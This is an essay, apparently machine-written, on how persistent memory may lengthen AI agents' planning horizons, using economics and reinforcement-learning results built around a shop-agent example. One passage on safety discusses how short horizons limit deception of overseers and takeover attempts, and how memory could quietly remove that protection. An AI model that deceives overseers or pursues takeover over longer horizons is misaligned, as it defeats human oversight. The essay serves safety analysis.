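# Persistent memory and the fading of information-driven short horizons in AI agents

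## How missing information shortens an agent's horizon

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, reading the results and choosing its next step. Its horizon is how far ahead consequences still affect that choice. Economists and reinforcement-learning researchers usually describe a horizon with a discount factor d between 0 and 1. The value of a reward one step away is multiplied by d, two steps away by d², and so on. This gives a horizon of roughly 1/(1−d) steps, which is about ten at d = 0.9 and about a hundred at d = 0.99. But an agent that cares a lot about the future can still behave as if its d were low because it knows too little about that future. Persistent memory, meaning any record that outlives one run of the agent and can affect later ones, seems like the obvious remedy.

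An agent running a small online shop, for example, might be told to make as much money as possible over the year. It starts every morning with an empty context (the text a model works from when producing its next output) and no record of earlier days. Today it can buy stock from a local wholesaler and sell it by evening for a sure profit of $40, or it can spend the same money on an order from a cheaper supplier, who wants payment in advance and promises delivery in ten days. The supplier is honest, and the order would bring a profit of $120, but the agent cannot tell whether suppliers deliver, so it takes the $40. Tomorrow it will face the same choice, knowing no more than it does today. Even if it did place the order one day, it would have no record of the supplier's promise when the goods arrived, so it could not learn from the delivery that the supplier was reliable.

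The case is realistic. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has had one of them run a small shop in its San Francisco lunchroom. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in charge of up to four simulated online stores for a year. The agent can't see base costs or exact demand, and about a quarter of the suppliers are frauds. When the transcript passes 120,000 tokens (a token is roughly four characters of text), the software drops the oldest exchanges until it has freed 60,000. The agent keeps information from those exchanges only if it has saved it in its notes, which are limited to 20. Finding things out also takes working time, as one message to suppliers uses 30 minutes of a ten-hour day.

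A similar environment, *MerchantBench* (2026), hides demand and each product's risk, and reveals supplier events and order outcomes only as they happen. Memory could help an agent learn about demand and product risk from a good record of sales, but old logs help it anticipate a supplier's failure only to the extent that the supplier's past predicts its future.

### Goals, reasoning and information

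The shop agent might take the $40 because its goal stops at the end of the day and it does not want the later money. In that case, a file on suppliers would not change its choice. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), describes the pure form of such an agent, which gives no weight to reward after the present step. Its example is a button that gains the agent 1 point in this episode and loses it 10 in the next. An episode is one bounded run of an agent, after which its working context is normally cleared; it lasts a day for the shop agent and a simulated year for Fan and colleagues. The agent with no interest in later reward presses the button, knowing about the later loss. Some researchers try to produce short-sightedness on purpose. Filan (2025) interviewed David Lindner of Google DeepMind about Myopic Optimization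 with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, which optimises each action for a human's judgement of whether it is good and so leaves any looking ahead to the human.

Weak reasoning can produce the same choice. Here the agent wants the $120 and has every fact it needs, but never works out that forgoing one sale pays for itself three times over. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, reports that language-model agents frequently choose actions that make sense locally but drift away from the overall objective. It adds that memory helps with this too, because a stored statement of the goal brings the agent back to it. If a note in the file reads "build up two suppliers by March" and the agent starts ordering, the note may have supplied part of the plan without adding any facts about suppliers. So a longer horizon after an agent gains memory doesn't by itself prove that the agent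 had lacked information.

The remaining cause is missing information. The agent wants the money and plans competently, but it does not know whether suppliers deliver. Its short horizon is information-driven, meaning that it would lengthen if the agent knew more, even if its goals stayed the same. Of the three causes, only this one should weaken when memory supplies the agent with facts.

Missing information can also make an agent look more patient. In a variant of the button story in *Open Problems with Myopia*, the 10-point penalty falls on every agent that acts after step 1,000. An agent that cares only about its own step, but is unsure which step it has reached, will leave the button alone if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past that point. If a calendar shows it an early date, it presses the button. So more knowledge doesn't always make behaviour look more patient,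 though it does in the shop example.

### The arithmetic of a weak signal

Why a well-meaning agent should count a later payoff for less than it is worth follows from a standard piece of statistics, signal extraction. The agent starts with a prior, its belief before it looks at the case in hand. It then receives a signal, a reading of this particular case that is right on average but contains noise. The best estimate lies between the two:

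estimate = prior + w × (signal − prior), where w = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance).

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a reading with a large noise variance is unreliable. The formula is exact when the prior and the noise both follow a bell curve.

Suppose that orders with unknown suppliers bring zero profit on average, because losses to fraud cancel out the gains from bargains, and that a typical order gains or loses about $100, a prior variance of 10,000. The agent studies the honest supplier's profile and gets a reading of $120, which is correct. But profiles are easy to fake, so such readings are typically off by $200, a noise variance of 40,000. Then w = 10,000/50,000 = 0.2, and the estimate is 0 + 0.2 × 120 = $24, so the agent takes the sure $40 instead. Now suppose that a record of earlier deliveries reduces the typical error to $50, a noise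 variance of 2,500. Then w = 10,000/12,500 = 0.8, the same reading yields an estimate of $96, and the agent places the order. The agent prefers the order whenever w is above 1/3, which means a noise variance below 20,000.

To an onlooker who knows what the order is worth, the agent without records appears impatient. It treats a dollar ten days away as worth 20 cents, just as an agent with perfect information and a daily discount factor of 0.85 would. That factor corresponds to a horizon of under seven days. With the records, the matching factor is about 0.98 and the horizon is about 45 days. The agent's goals are the same in both cases. In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2022) use the term "as-if discounting" for choices like these, which look impatient but come from uncertainty about later outcomes.

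The agent also shrinks its estimates of losses. If a $40 sale today will lead to $120 in refunds next week, an agent with w = 0.2 counts the refunds as $24 and makes the sale. It is insensitive to the future rather than pessimistic about it. Had the average order brought $150, the same weak signal would have given an estimate of $144, and the agent would have ordered at once, though for a poor reason, since most of that estimate comes from the average. Missing information makes an agent pass up later gains only when its prior expectation of them is low.

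### Where the uncertainty comes from

Informational friction is anything that keeps an agent from knowing what bears on its choice, including noise, missing records, unread records, and doubts about other agents. It shortens horizons in three ways. First, estimates of later payoffs are noisy, usually more so the further off the payoff is, so the agent rightly adjusts them towards the average. Second, the agent's model of its environment may be unreliable, so that it cannot tell what its actions will lead to. If it is 90% confident in each step of a ten-step plan, it can be only about 35% confident in the whole plan. Third, the agent may be unsure what other agents know and will do, which makes any plan that depends on them risky.

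First-order uncertainty is uncertainty about the facts, such as whether the supplier is honest. Higher-order uncertainty is uncertainty about what others believe about the facts, about each other's beliefs, and so on. For example, the supplier may keep its best price for shops that it expects to return. Even a shop agent that is sure the supplier is honest may not know whether the supplier expects it to return, and the supplier may not know whether the agent expects the discount. Each side can therefore hold back even though both know the facts and would gain by cooperating.

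*Myopia and Anchoring* (Angeletos and Huo, 2021), an economics paper, links such doubts to short-sightedness and to a second distortion, anchoring, in which present behaviour depends on past beliefs or past behaviour because the agent only partly absorbs new evidence. The signal-extraction formula already implies anchoring, since the weight not given to the signal stays on the old belief. Suppose the shop agent now keeps records and values an order with its supplier at $96. The supplier then changes hands, and new evidence points to a loss of $100. If the agent adjusts its estimate by only a fifth of the difference, the estimate falls to about $57, which still beats the $40 sale, so it orders again. The agent that woke up with no records could not have made this mistake, because it had no earlier estimate to anchor on.

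### What one episode can hand to the next

A language model by itself carries nothing over. Each call to it starts from scratch, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states the consequence: without stored experience, "every episode is the agent's first". Memory has to come from machinery around the model or from changes to the model. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the agent's choice as

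a = π(x, R(M, x), g),

where x is the current input, R(M, x) is what the agent reads out of its memory M, g stands for its goals, and π is the rule that turns all this into an action. After each action a further function updates M with what happened. Memory here acts as a belief state, a summary of the past that stands in for those facts about the world which the agent cannot observe directly. For the shop agent, it supplies tomorrow's prior.

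Long context is the simplest of four channels that can carry information from one episode to the next. The developer keeps the transcript of earlier episodes and gives it to the model again, word for word. Once the transcript no longer fits in the context window, some systems drop the oldest turns and others replace them with summaries, and later with summaries of summaries. Each round of summarizing tends to lose rare details. Du gives the example of an instruction never to call the production database directly, which may survive the first compression but tends to vanish by the third. Even when the transcript fits, models recall material in the middle of a long text less reliably than material at either end.

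Retrieval keeps the records outside the model and fetches a few when the agent needs them. In the most common design, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026), software converts each record into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the current query, and copies the nearest matches into the context. The store can preserve past dealings in their original form. But the agent may never have written down the late delivery, or the search may miss it because it ranks records by similarity to the query, not by usefulness. Du points out that an agent asked why something crashed needs the crash log from two sessions ago, which may not resemble the question. Records also go out of date, and without dates or version numbers an agent cannot tell a supplier's old terms from the current ones.

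A shared log is a record that several agents write to and read from. If ten agents run ten shops and one is defrauded, it can warn the other nine through the log. The log can also give each agent some idea of what the others know. However, two agents may write conflicting entries at the same time, and an entry can only help agents that read it. According to Du, current frameworks either share everything, including private matters, or give each agent a store that the others cannot open.

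The last channel is the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training sets. Further training on past episodes can build their lessons into the weights, so that the agent starts the morning already inclined to trust the honest supplier and has nothing to look up. Huang and colleagues note that changing weights takes a lot of computation and may distort or overwrite what the model had learned before. A particular fact is also hard to find in the weights and harder to delete. For these reasons, most deployed agents rely on stores that people can inspect. Continual learning, which means improvement from experience after deployment, can happen through stored text or updated weights, and it matters which one a claim is about because the two fail differently.

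### Why it matters, and four positions

Alignment researchers have considered short horizons somewhat safer, because deceiving an overseer usually means giving up immediate reward for more later. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* likewise suggests that AIs which optimise a single action may be less likely to attempt a takeover than those which optimise a whole episode. An agent that is short-sighted only because it lacks information offers this protection until somebody gives it a memory. It can then become far-sighted with no change in its goals. In Du's notation, M grows while g stays the same, so a check on the goals alone would miss the change.

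The essay *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* describes a different danger, in which what an agent learns changes how it interprets its goals. For example, an agent that comes to believe that "people" includes some AIs would apply its commitment to being helpful and honest to people very differently. An agent's horizon can lengthen without any change in how it interprets its goals.

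Whether memory will lengthen agents' horizons is disputed. The view most optimistic about capability is that each recorded episode removes some noise, so w rises towards 1 and the as-if discounting fades. A second view is that the world keeps changing, so old records lose their value as new ones come in, and w stops rising before it reaches 1 even for an agent that forgets nothing. Others hold that memory adds a different kind of short-sightedness by tying the agent to past conclusions and habits. The most sceptical view is that missing information never caused the short horizon. On this view, an agent that was trained on short tasks, or that plans badly, would still take the $40 even with a perfect file on every supplier in the market.

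## The case that accumulated evidence lengthens the horizon

The view that accumulated evidence lengthens the horizon is easiest to defend for a single agent in a stable world, where a note about suppliers or demand written in January is still accurate in December. If the agent wants the later money and can plan for it, it lacks only knowledge, and each recorded episode adds some. Economists have worked out how a noisy forecast shrinks the apparent value of a later payoff, and reinforcement-learning researchers have worked out how far ahead an agent should plan when it has learned about its environment from limited data. In both sets of results, more evidence justifies a longer horizon, but they differ a good deal on how fast the horizon grows.

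### From forecasting noise to a discount curve

Every order in the shop example took ten days, so the noise had a single level. Gabaix and Laibson let it depend on the delay. Their agent is perfectly patient, and would value a known reward in a month exactly as much as the same reward today. But it doesn't know what later rewards will be worth. It imagines each one and gets a signal, with more noise the further off the reward is. If μ is the average value of such rewards, the signal-extraction formula gives

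estimate = μ + D(t) × (signal − μ), where D(t) = 1 / (1 + noise variance at delay t / prior variance).

D(t) is the weight w from the shop example, with numerator and denominator divided by the prior variance. Because the noise averages to zero, the agent's average estimate of a reward whose true value is u is μ + D(t)(u − μ). When μ is zero, this is D(t) × u, as if the agent discounted the reward by a factor of D(t).

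The shape of the curve depends on how fast the noise grows. Gabaix and Laibson concentrate on noise variance proportional to the delay, which is what results if every intervening step adds an independent shock of the same size. With α for one step's noise variance divided by the prior variance,

D(t) = 1/(1 + αt).

In the shop, a noise variance of 40,000 at ten days is 4,000 per day. The prior variance was 10,000, so α = 0.4 and D(10) = 0.2, as before. Delivery records that reduce the ten-day noise variance to 2,500 lower α to 0.025 and raise D(10) to 0.8.

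No single discount factor d fits this curve, because the implied discount rate, α/(1 + αt), falls as the delay grows. The horizon can be measured as the delay at which a reward counts half as much as an immediate one. This delay is 1/α, or ten steps when α = 0.1. For the shop agent, it is two and a half days without records and 40 days with them. d would be constant only if the noise variance grew exponentially with the delay, an assumption that Gabaix and Laibson call heroic.

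The curve also makes the agent change its mind in a predictable way. Suppose α is 0.1 and the agent can choose either 10 points on some date or 15 points ten steps later. Twenty steps before the earlier date, its average estimates are 10/3 = 3.3 and 15/4 = 3.75, so it leans towards waiting. When the date arrives, the estimates are 10 and 7.5, so it takes the 10 points. People who know their tastes produce such reversals will sometimes pay to bind themselves in advance. Gabaix and Laibson's agent never would, because it expects to have better information when it makes the later choice.

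If as-if discounting comes from ignorance, patience should vary with how well an agent knows the subject. Gabaix and Laibson collect evidence that it does. Monkeys given an abstract choice on a computer screen act as if they discounted rewards by 10% per second, but they show very little discounting in a foraging task with the same timing. When researchers explained to older American workers how Social Security payments rise with later retirement, early retirement fell by four percentage points over the next year. People's measured discount rates in one area of life also only weakly predict their rates in another, which is odd if impatience is a fixed trait. However, these studies concern familiarity and explanation, and none isolates the effect of memory.

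### What further signals add

If the agent averages n independent signals of the same payoff, the noise variance falls to 1/n of its original value, so α becomes α/n. With α = 0.1 and a payoff 20 steps away, D is 0.33 for one signal, 0.67 for four and 0.89 for sixteen. The delay at which a reward is discounted by half rises from 10 steps to 40 and then 160. Under this formula, that delay is proportional to the number of signals and has no upper limit.

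Behaviour may change much more abruptly than D does. Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a driver who loses 2 by swerving or 4 by hitting the pothole ahead. The average loss from a pothole is 1, with a variance of 1, and the noise variance from a distance is 9. The driver's estimate of the loss therefore averages 1.3, and the driver stays on course. Four independent looks would raise the average estimate to only 1.9, but five would raise it to 2.1, and the driver would swerve. An agent that gathers records could likewise make the same short-sighted choice for many episodes and then switch.

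Averaging reduces noise much less when the errors are correlated. If any two errors have a correlation of 0.2, perhaps because every forecast comes from the same language model with the same blind spots, the noise variance of the average is the original variance times 0.2 + 0.8/n. At least a fifth of the original variance remains however large n becomes, so D at 20 steps cannot exceed 1/(1 + 0.2 × 2) = 0.71. Sixteen such signals reduce noise only as much as four independent ones, and no number of them can reduce it more than five independent ones would.

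In the benchmark version of the model, an agent that remembers its old forecasts of a payoff chooses exactly as it would if it had forgotten them. Gabaix and Laibson explain in a footnote that the noise in a forecast there is a sum of shocks, one for each step that remains, and that each passing step removes one. Yesterday's forecast is therefore just today's forecast with an extra shock added, and the agent learns nothing more from it. However, records of how orders similar to the current one turned out can make today's forecast more accurate, which lowers α.

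In a variant of the model, the agent's information has gaps instead of noise. The later payoff is the sum of N independent parts, and the agent knows n of them exactly and assumes the average value for each of the rest. It then responds to a share n/N of the payoff's true variation, so D = n/N. For example, if the profit on an order depends on ten equally important facts, D is 0.2 when the agent's notes cover two of them and 0.8 when they cover eight. This version suits retrieval from a store of notes rather well, since every missing note leaves a gap.

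### Planning with a model learned from data

Gabaix and Laibson's agent forecasts payoffs directly. An agent that acts over many steps also needs a model of what its actions lead to, and looking far ahead with a poor model can do harm. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied this in Markov decision processes, a standard formal setting in which the agent's action in each state determines its reward and the probabilities of the next state. Their agent estimates those probabilities by counting what happened in its data, then computes the best plan as if the estimates were exact. The researchers score the plan with the true discount factor but let the agent plan with a smaller one.

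The smaller factor can earn a better score because it reduces overfitting, which means fitting a plan to accidents in the data. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. At d = 0, only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward in every state can be best, whatever the transition probabilities are. As d rises, the set of policies that would be best under some transition probabilities grows, and no policy leaves it. With ten states and two actions, this set contains at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies when d is close enough to 1. The more policies a planner compares using noisy estimates, the more likely it is to choose one that looks good only because the model is wrong.

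Jiang and colleagues proved an upper limit on the loss. Let H = 1/(1−d) be the planning horizon and H_eval the true one, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Then, with high probability,

loss ≤ (H_eval − H) + 2εH².

The difference H_eval − H is the price of ignoring rewards beyond the planning horizon, and it disappears when the agent plans over the full horizon. The price of model error is 2εH². It rises with the square of H because the error recurs at every step of the plan and each time distorts a total of future rewards that can be as large as H. The size of the error is

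ε = √(log(2SAP/δ) / 2n),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, P the number of candidate policies, δ the probability that the limit fails, and n the number of times the agent has observed each action in each state.

The derivative of the limit with respect to H is −1 + 4εH, so the limit is lowest at H = 1/(4ε). If P stays fixed, ε falls as 1/√n, so quadrupling the data halves ε and doubles this horizon, for example from five steps at ε = 0.05 to ten at ε = 0.025. The horizon stops growing when it reaches H_eval, because the agent is then looking as far ahead as the task requires.

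This horizon minimizes a bound on the loss, and the loss itself may be lowest at quite a different horizon. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plotted the bound for random environments with ten states, two actions and a true horizon of 100 steps. The bound was lowest at the full horizon only with more than about 900,000 samples. With 25 observations of each action in each state, the formula gives a best d of zero.

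Planning did better in the actual experiments. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of this kind, in which each action could lead to five of the ten states. For each environment, they produced 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes (5, 10, 20 and 50 trajectories), with ten random actions per trajectory. The agent built a model from each dataset and planned with eleven different discount factors from 0 to 0.99. The loss formed a U-shaped curve when plotted against the discount factor used for planning. The best factor rose with the amount of data, and this correlation was positive in almost every individual environment. Arumugam and colleagues later reproduced the pattern.

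However, the best horizons were very short. Even with 50 trajectories, or about 25 observations of each action in each state, the average best discount factor was no higher than 0.65, which gives a horizon of under three steps when the true one was 100. The horizon also grew more slowly than the square-root rule predicts. Ten times the data should multiply it by 3.2, but the average discount factors all lay between 0.40 and 0.65, which allows at most a 1.7-fold increase. The random environments are probably part of the reason. When each action scatters the agent over half of the states, its effects fade within a few steps, so planning further ahead gains little. Planning further would help more in a shop whose suppliers give better terms to loyal customers.

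Jiang and colleagues also tested an agent that had an accurate model but too little computing time to use it fully. It planned by simulating possible futures in a standard test problem called RockSample. The best planning depth rose as the number of simulated futures increased from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000. The curve looks just like the one for missing data, but a record of the past would not have helped this agent because its model was already accurate.

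### Why a careful agent would shorten its own horizon

The researchers set the discount factor in these experiments, so the results concern the horizon an agent should use. A developer who wanted the horizon to grow with the data would need a way to adjust it. Jiang and colleagues tried cross-validation, in which the agent plans on part of its data and tests the plan on the rest. This method did nearly as well as the best fixed factor for each data size, while no single fixed factor did well at every size.

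An agent that reasons about its own ignorance may not need a lower discount factor. In *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez (2021) proved that two kinds of cautious agent arrive at the same policy. One trusts its learned model but multiplies its discount factor by 1 − k. The other keeps the true discount factor but mixes its learned model with one in which every state is equally likely to come next, giving the latter a weight of k. The second agent pulls its whole model of the world towards a prior, as Gabaix and Laibson's agent does with its estimate of a payoff.

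The equivalence also implies how fast the horizon grows. If the agent's prior carries as much weight as *a* observations, then *k* = *a*/(*a* + *n*) after *n* real observations. If the true *d* is 0.99 and *a* is 10, then after 10 observations of each action in each state, *k* is 0.5 and the agent plans as if its horizon were two steps. The horizon is about nine steps after 90 observations and about 50 after 990. Until it nears the true limit of 100 steps, the horizon grows almost in proportion to the data, as it does in Gabaix and Laibson's model.

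The result holds when the agent has equal amounts of data on every state and action. Otherwise, a single shortened horizon is a crude substitute for a prior, because it applies the same discount to a supplier with 500 deliveries on file as to one with five. An agent with a proper prior would make long plans with the well-known supplier and short ones with the one it has little data on. Rathnam and colleagues expected a single discount factor to do worse when data is uneven, but their simulations did not clearly show this.

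### Carrying experience from one task to the next

The analysis so far treats the agent's records as data on one task. Deployed agents move between similar but not identical tasks, and memory is most useful to them if the lessons carry over. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) extends Jiang and colleagues' analysis to this case. The agent faces T tasks in turn, all with the same states, actions and rewards. The transition probabilities differ between tasks, but they always lie within σ of a common average that the agent doesn't know. In each task, the agent gets m observations of every action in every state. A shop agent that starts with a new supplier each month is in a similar position if suppliers in its trade mostly behave alike.

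Earlier tasks become the agent's prior. It averages the frequencies that it observed in them, then mixes this average with the frequencies from the current task. In task t the earlier tasks get the share

1 / (1 + σ²m(1 + 1/t)).

With m = 5 and σ = 0.01, this is over 99.9%, so the agent relies almost entirely on its memory. With σ = 0.5, the figure settles at about 44%. σ has the same role here as the prior variance in the shop example.

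The bound on the agent's average loss has the same form as before, with one term for ignoring distant rewards and another for model error. If σ = 0, the tasks are identical and the model error falls as 1/√(mT), just as if the agent had made mT observations of one task. The horizon that minimizes the bound then grows with the square root of the number of tasks. If σ is above zero, part of the error doesn't depend on T. For small σ and m, this part is roughly proportional to σ, so halving the differences between tasks would about double the longest horizon that memory of earlier tasks can justify. To get past that limit, the agent needs more observations of the current task, because even records of a thousand earlier suppliers don't tell it how this one differs from the average.

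Khetarpal and colleagues tested the method on 15 tasks, with ten states, two actions and m = 5, and averaged the results over 100 runs. With closely related tasks (σ about 0.01), the best planning factor rose from below 0.5 to above 0.7 as the agent gained experience, which lengthens the horizon from under two steps to more than three. An agent that started every task afresh did not improve. At σ = 0.025, the gains came more slowly. With only loosely related tasks (σ = 0.047), the best factor stayed near 0.5, though the agent did no worse than it had in its first task.

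These figures come from an agent that estimates σ as it goes. It did worse in the early tasks than an agent given the true value, but later caught up. The estimate matters because using memory indiscriminately is risky. An agent that pooled all its data, as though there were only one task, did as well as the others when the tasks were nearly identical, but when they differed more, it kept making errors that further tasks did not remove.

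Khetarpal and colleagues also tested rules for raising the discount factor over time. Planning with a factor of 0.99 from the start gave a very high loss. Rules that began low and rose did about as well as the best fixed factor picked in hindsight, and better in later tasks. They based one rule on the bound, which is lowest at d = (1−C)/(1+C), where C is the remaining model error. Their proposition sets d to 1 once C drops below a half, but this is an algebra error. The formula holds for every C between 0 and 1, so the matching horizon, (1+C)/(2C), lengthens smoothly as the error shrinks instead of jumping to infinity.

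The theory assumes a simulator that gives the agent m observations of every action in every state, including actions the agent would never choose. A real agent has less to learn from, because its records cover only what it did. For example, a shop agent that always takes the $40 sale collects no evidence about deliveries.

### What the agent cannot see, and whether it will look

The shop agent also never observes a supplier's honesty directly. It sees only a profile, which two very different suppliers may share. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, studied how such limited information affects the horizon an agent needs. They generated 10,000 random environments with ten states, then merged states so an agent could distinguish only eight, six, four, two or one of them. For each version, they found the discount factor above which looking further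 ahead no longer changes the best policy. This threshold tended to fall as the number of distinguishable states fell. With a single observation for all ten states, the best policy was to maximize immediate reward.

The reason is that an agent that cannot tell situations apart has less control over what happens next. If it can't distinguish honest suppliers from frauds, choosing between two of them hardly affects what it can expect next month. The agents in these environments had no memory and acted only on their latest observation. Notes on past deliveries would let an agent distinguish suppliers with matching profiles, which amounts to splitting a merged state again. The experiment therefore suggests that memory would give such an agent a reason to look further ahead, but it did not test this.

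Lefebvre and Durand also trained 150 agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, using five discount factors and three levels of sensor noise. The longest horizon was best with clean sensors, but a shorter one could do better with moderate noise. None of the agents learned the task with heavy noise.

A short horizon can also keep an agent from gathering the evidence that would lengthen it. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an agent that plans only for reward with one that also values observations for reducing its uncertainty. In Diagnosis and Bandit, two test problems that require several observations, the agents behaved identically at d = 0.9. Both stopped after about six observations in Diagnosis and two in Bandit, because the horizon was shorter than the number of observations needed to resolve the uncertainty. At d = 0.99, the information-seeking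 agent's success rate was higher by 7 percentage points in Diagnosis and 22 in Bandit.

Those agents really did discount the future, whereas an agent whose short horizon comes from missing information wants the later reward and so has a reason to find out more about it. In the shop example, the agent without delivery records values the order at $24 and the sale at $40, so trying the supplier costs it $16 on average. But its $24 estimate has a typical error of about $89. Suppose that one order reveals what the supplier is really worth, and that this never changes. The agent can then reorder from a good supplier and drop a bad one, which is worth about $28 on average each time the choice comes up again, so a single repeat more than covers the $16. An agent without persistent memory forgets the result by the next day and gains none of the $28, so it has no reason to collect the evidence and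 is right to choose the sale every day.

### How fast the horizon grows in a stable world

*Eureka* (2026), a paper on coordinating AI agents for scientific research, contains a simple rule for planning depth. An agent should plan a step in advance only if the chance that the step will still make sense when its turn comes is at least c/(c + b), where b is the benefit if it does and c is the loss if it does not. Under this rule, more uncertainty never increases the best depth. If b and c are equal, the chance must be at least one half, and halving the uncertainty about each step roughly doubles the best depth. An agent that is 90% sure of each step should plan six steps ahead, one that is 95% sure should plan 13, and one that is 99% sure should plan 68.

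Analyses differ on how fast experience removes that doubt. In *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments*, Xu, Dong and Van Roy (2022) proved that an agent collecting its own data in one unbroken run of T steps keeps its total loss within good limits if it plans with d = 1 − √(SA/T), a horizon of √(T/SA). With ten states and two actions, the horizon is ten steps for a run of 2,000 steps and 100 steps for a run of 200,000. If the horizon stays fixed regardless of the run's length, some loss per step remains permanently. The horizon of the agent in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) also grows, but much more slowly. Khetarpal and colleagues report that it is the fifth root of the length of the current phase of the agent's life.

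| Analysis | What accumulates | Horizon grows with | Evidence needed to double it | Evidence needed for ten times the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabaix and Laibson | independent signals of a payoff | the amount of evidence | 2 times | 10 times |
| Jiang and colleagues | observations of each action in each state | its square root | 4 times | 100 times |
| Khetarpal and colleagues, identical tasks | earlier tasks | its square root | 4 times | 100 times |
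| Xu and colleagues | steps in one run | its square root | 4 times | 100 times |
| *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* | steps in one phase | its fifth root | 32 times | 100,000 times |

The proportional and square-root rates differ because they depend on different measures of error. A Bayesian agent weighs evidence by its variance, which falls as 1/n. Jiang and colleagues' bound depends on the typical size of an error, which is the square root of the variance and so falls as 1/√n. The proportional rate describes how an agent with the right prior would behave on average, while the square-root rate comes with a guarantee against unlucky samples.

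The difference is large for a deployed agent. Suppose the shop agent has ten useful records, gains one a day and needs a horizon ten times as long. It would need 100 records at the proportional rate, which takes three months, and 1,000 at the square-root rate, which takes almost three years. At the fifth-root rate it would need a million, which takes more than 2,700 years. Each record must also bring new information, concern a case like the current one and still be true when the agent reads it, and the last condition fails first in a drifting environment.

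## The case that a changing world preserves the friction despite perfect recall

A record of last month's demand stays accurate about last month, but it tells an agent less and less about today. An agent that forgets nothing can therefore stop improving well short of full knowledge. Suppose the shop agent sells mugs and wants to know the underlying demand for them, measured in orders a day above or below the long-run average. Demand drifts according to

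ξₜ = ρξₜ₋₁ + ηₜ,

where ξₜ is demand on day t, ηₜ is a new shock that averages zero, and the persistence ρ is the share of today's deviation that survives until tomorrow. The agent never observes ξₜ. It sees only the day's orders, xₜ = ξₜ + uₜ, where uₜ is noise from customers who happen to buy or not to buy.

Every agent in Angeletos and Huo's model economy faces this problem. Each agent receives a new private signal every period and remembers all the earlier ones, so its memory is already perfect. Yet as a group, the agents behave as though they gave too little weight to the future and too much to the past.

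### Where learning levels off

Take ρ = 0.9, a shock variance of 1 and a noise variance of 9. A typical shock then moves demand by one order a day, while chance moves the day's sales by three. Before it has any records, the agent knows only the long-run average, around which demand has a variance of 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26. Every day it carries its old estimate forward and corrects it by a share g of the surprise:

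estimateₜ = ρ × estimateₜ₋₁ + g × (xₜ − ρ × estimateₜ₋₁).

The share g, called the gain, is the signal-extraction weight w, recalculated each day with yesterday's knowledge as the prior. If yesterday's estimate had error variance V, today's forecast has error variance 0.81V + 1, because some of the old error fades and a new shock arrives. So g = (0.81V + 1)/(0.81V + 10), and the error variance after today's observation is 9g.

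Over the first five observations, the error variance falls from 3.32 to 2.62, 2.32, 2.18 and 2.12. It then levels off at 2.06, and the gain settles at 0.23. From then on, new shocks arrive as fast as the agent learns about the old ones, with each night adding 0.61 to the variance and each day's sales removing the same amount.

If demand had never changed, the same agent would have reached an error variance of 1.17 after six observations and 0.09 after a hundred. Because demand drifts, old records hardly matter. A signal k days old gets only 0.69ᵏ times the weight of today's. The ten latest signals therefore carry 97% of the total weight, and a ten-year log is only slightly more useful than a ten-day log.

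The agent removes 37% of its initial uncertainty after one observation, but never more than 61%. On average, its estimate reflects 61% of the true deviation in demand, so it continues to undervalue whatever depends on the other 39%. Slower drift raises this limit but makes the agent take longer to approach it. With ρ = 0.99 and a shock variance of 0.1, demand varies about as much in the long run, but the error variance falls to 0.83. The agent then needs 17 observations to come within 5% of its limiting error variance, compared with five in the original case.

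### Doubts about what others believe

Many decisions also depend on what other agents will do. A shop might gain from stocking a new line when demand is strong, and gain more if other shops will stock it too, because a wide choice attracts shoppers to the marketplace. Angeletos and Huo write the best action of agent i as

aᵢₜ = Eᵢₜ[φξₜ + (d − s)aᵢₜ₊₁ + saₜ₊₁].

Eᵢₜ is the agent's expectation given its own signals, aᵢₜ₊₁ is its own next action, and aₜ₊₁ is the average next action of all agents. The number φ measures how strongly present demand affects the choice, and d is the total weight on the next period. The strategic weight s is the part of d that falls on other agents' behaviour, and it can range from zero to just under d.

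If every agent sees demand perfectly and knows that the others do, the average action is a*ₜ = φξₜ/(1 − ρd). It depends on the total d but not on how d divides between an agent's own plans and those of others, because an agent can predict the others as easily as itself.

Noise breaks this equality. Suppose that all the shops receive news about next month's demand, but each reads it with some private error and absorbs a share w = 0.8. The average belief about demand then moves by 0.8 of the true change. Each shop knows that the others absorb 0.8 of the true change on average, but its own estimate of that change has also moved, on average, by only 0.8 of it. The average belief about others' beliefs therefore moves by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the true change, and the average belief one level further up moves by 0.51. With w = 0.2, the average belief about others' beliefs would move by only 0.04.

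Angeletos and Lian (2018), in *Forward Guidance without Common Knowledge*, studied how this affects reactions to news about a distant event. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Their agents receive one signal about an event T periods away and learn nothing more until it happens. In a version with the same pattern of powers of w, the group responds as if its discount factor were

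d′ = (d − s) + sw.

With d = 0.99, s = 0.5 and w = 0.8, d′ is 0.89, which cuts the horizon from 100 steps to nine. News of an event ten steps away then changes present behaviour 38% as much as it would under common knowledge, even if the average forecast of the event is the same in both cases.

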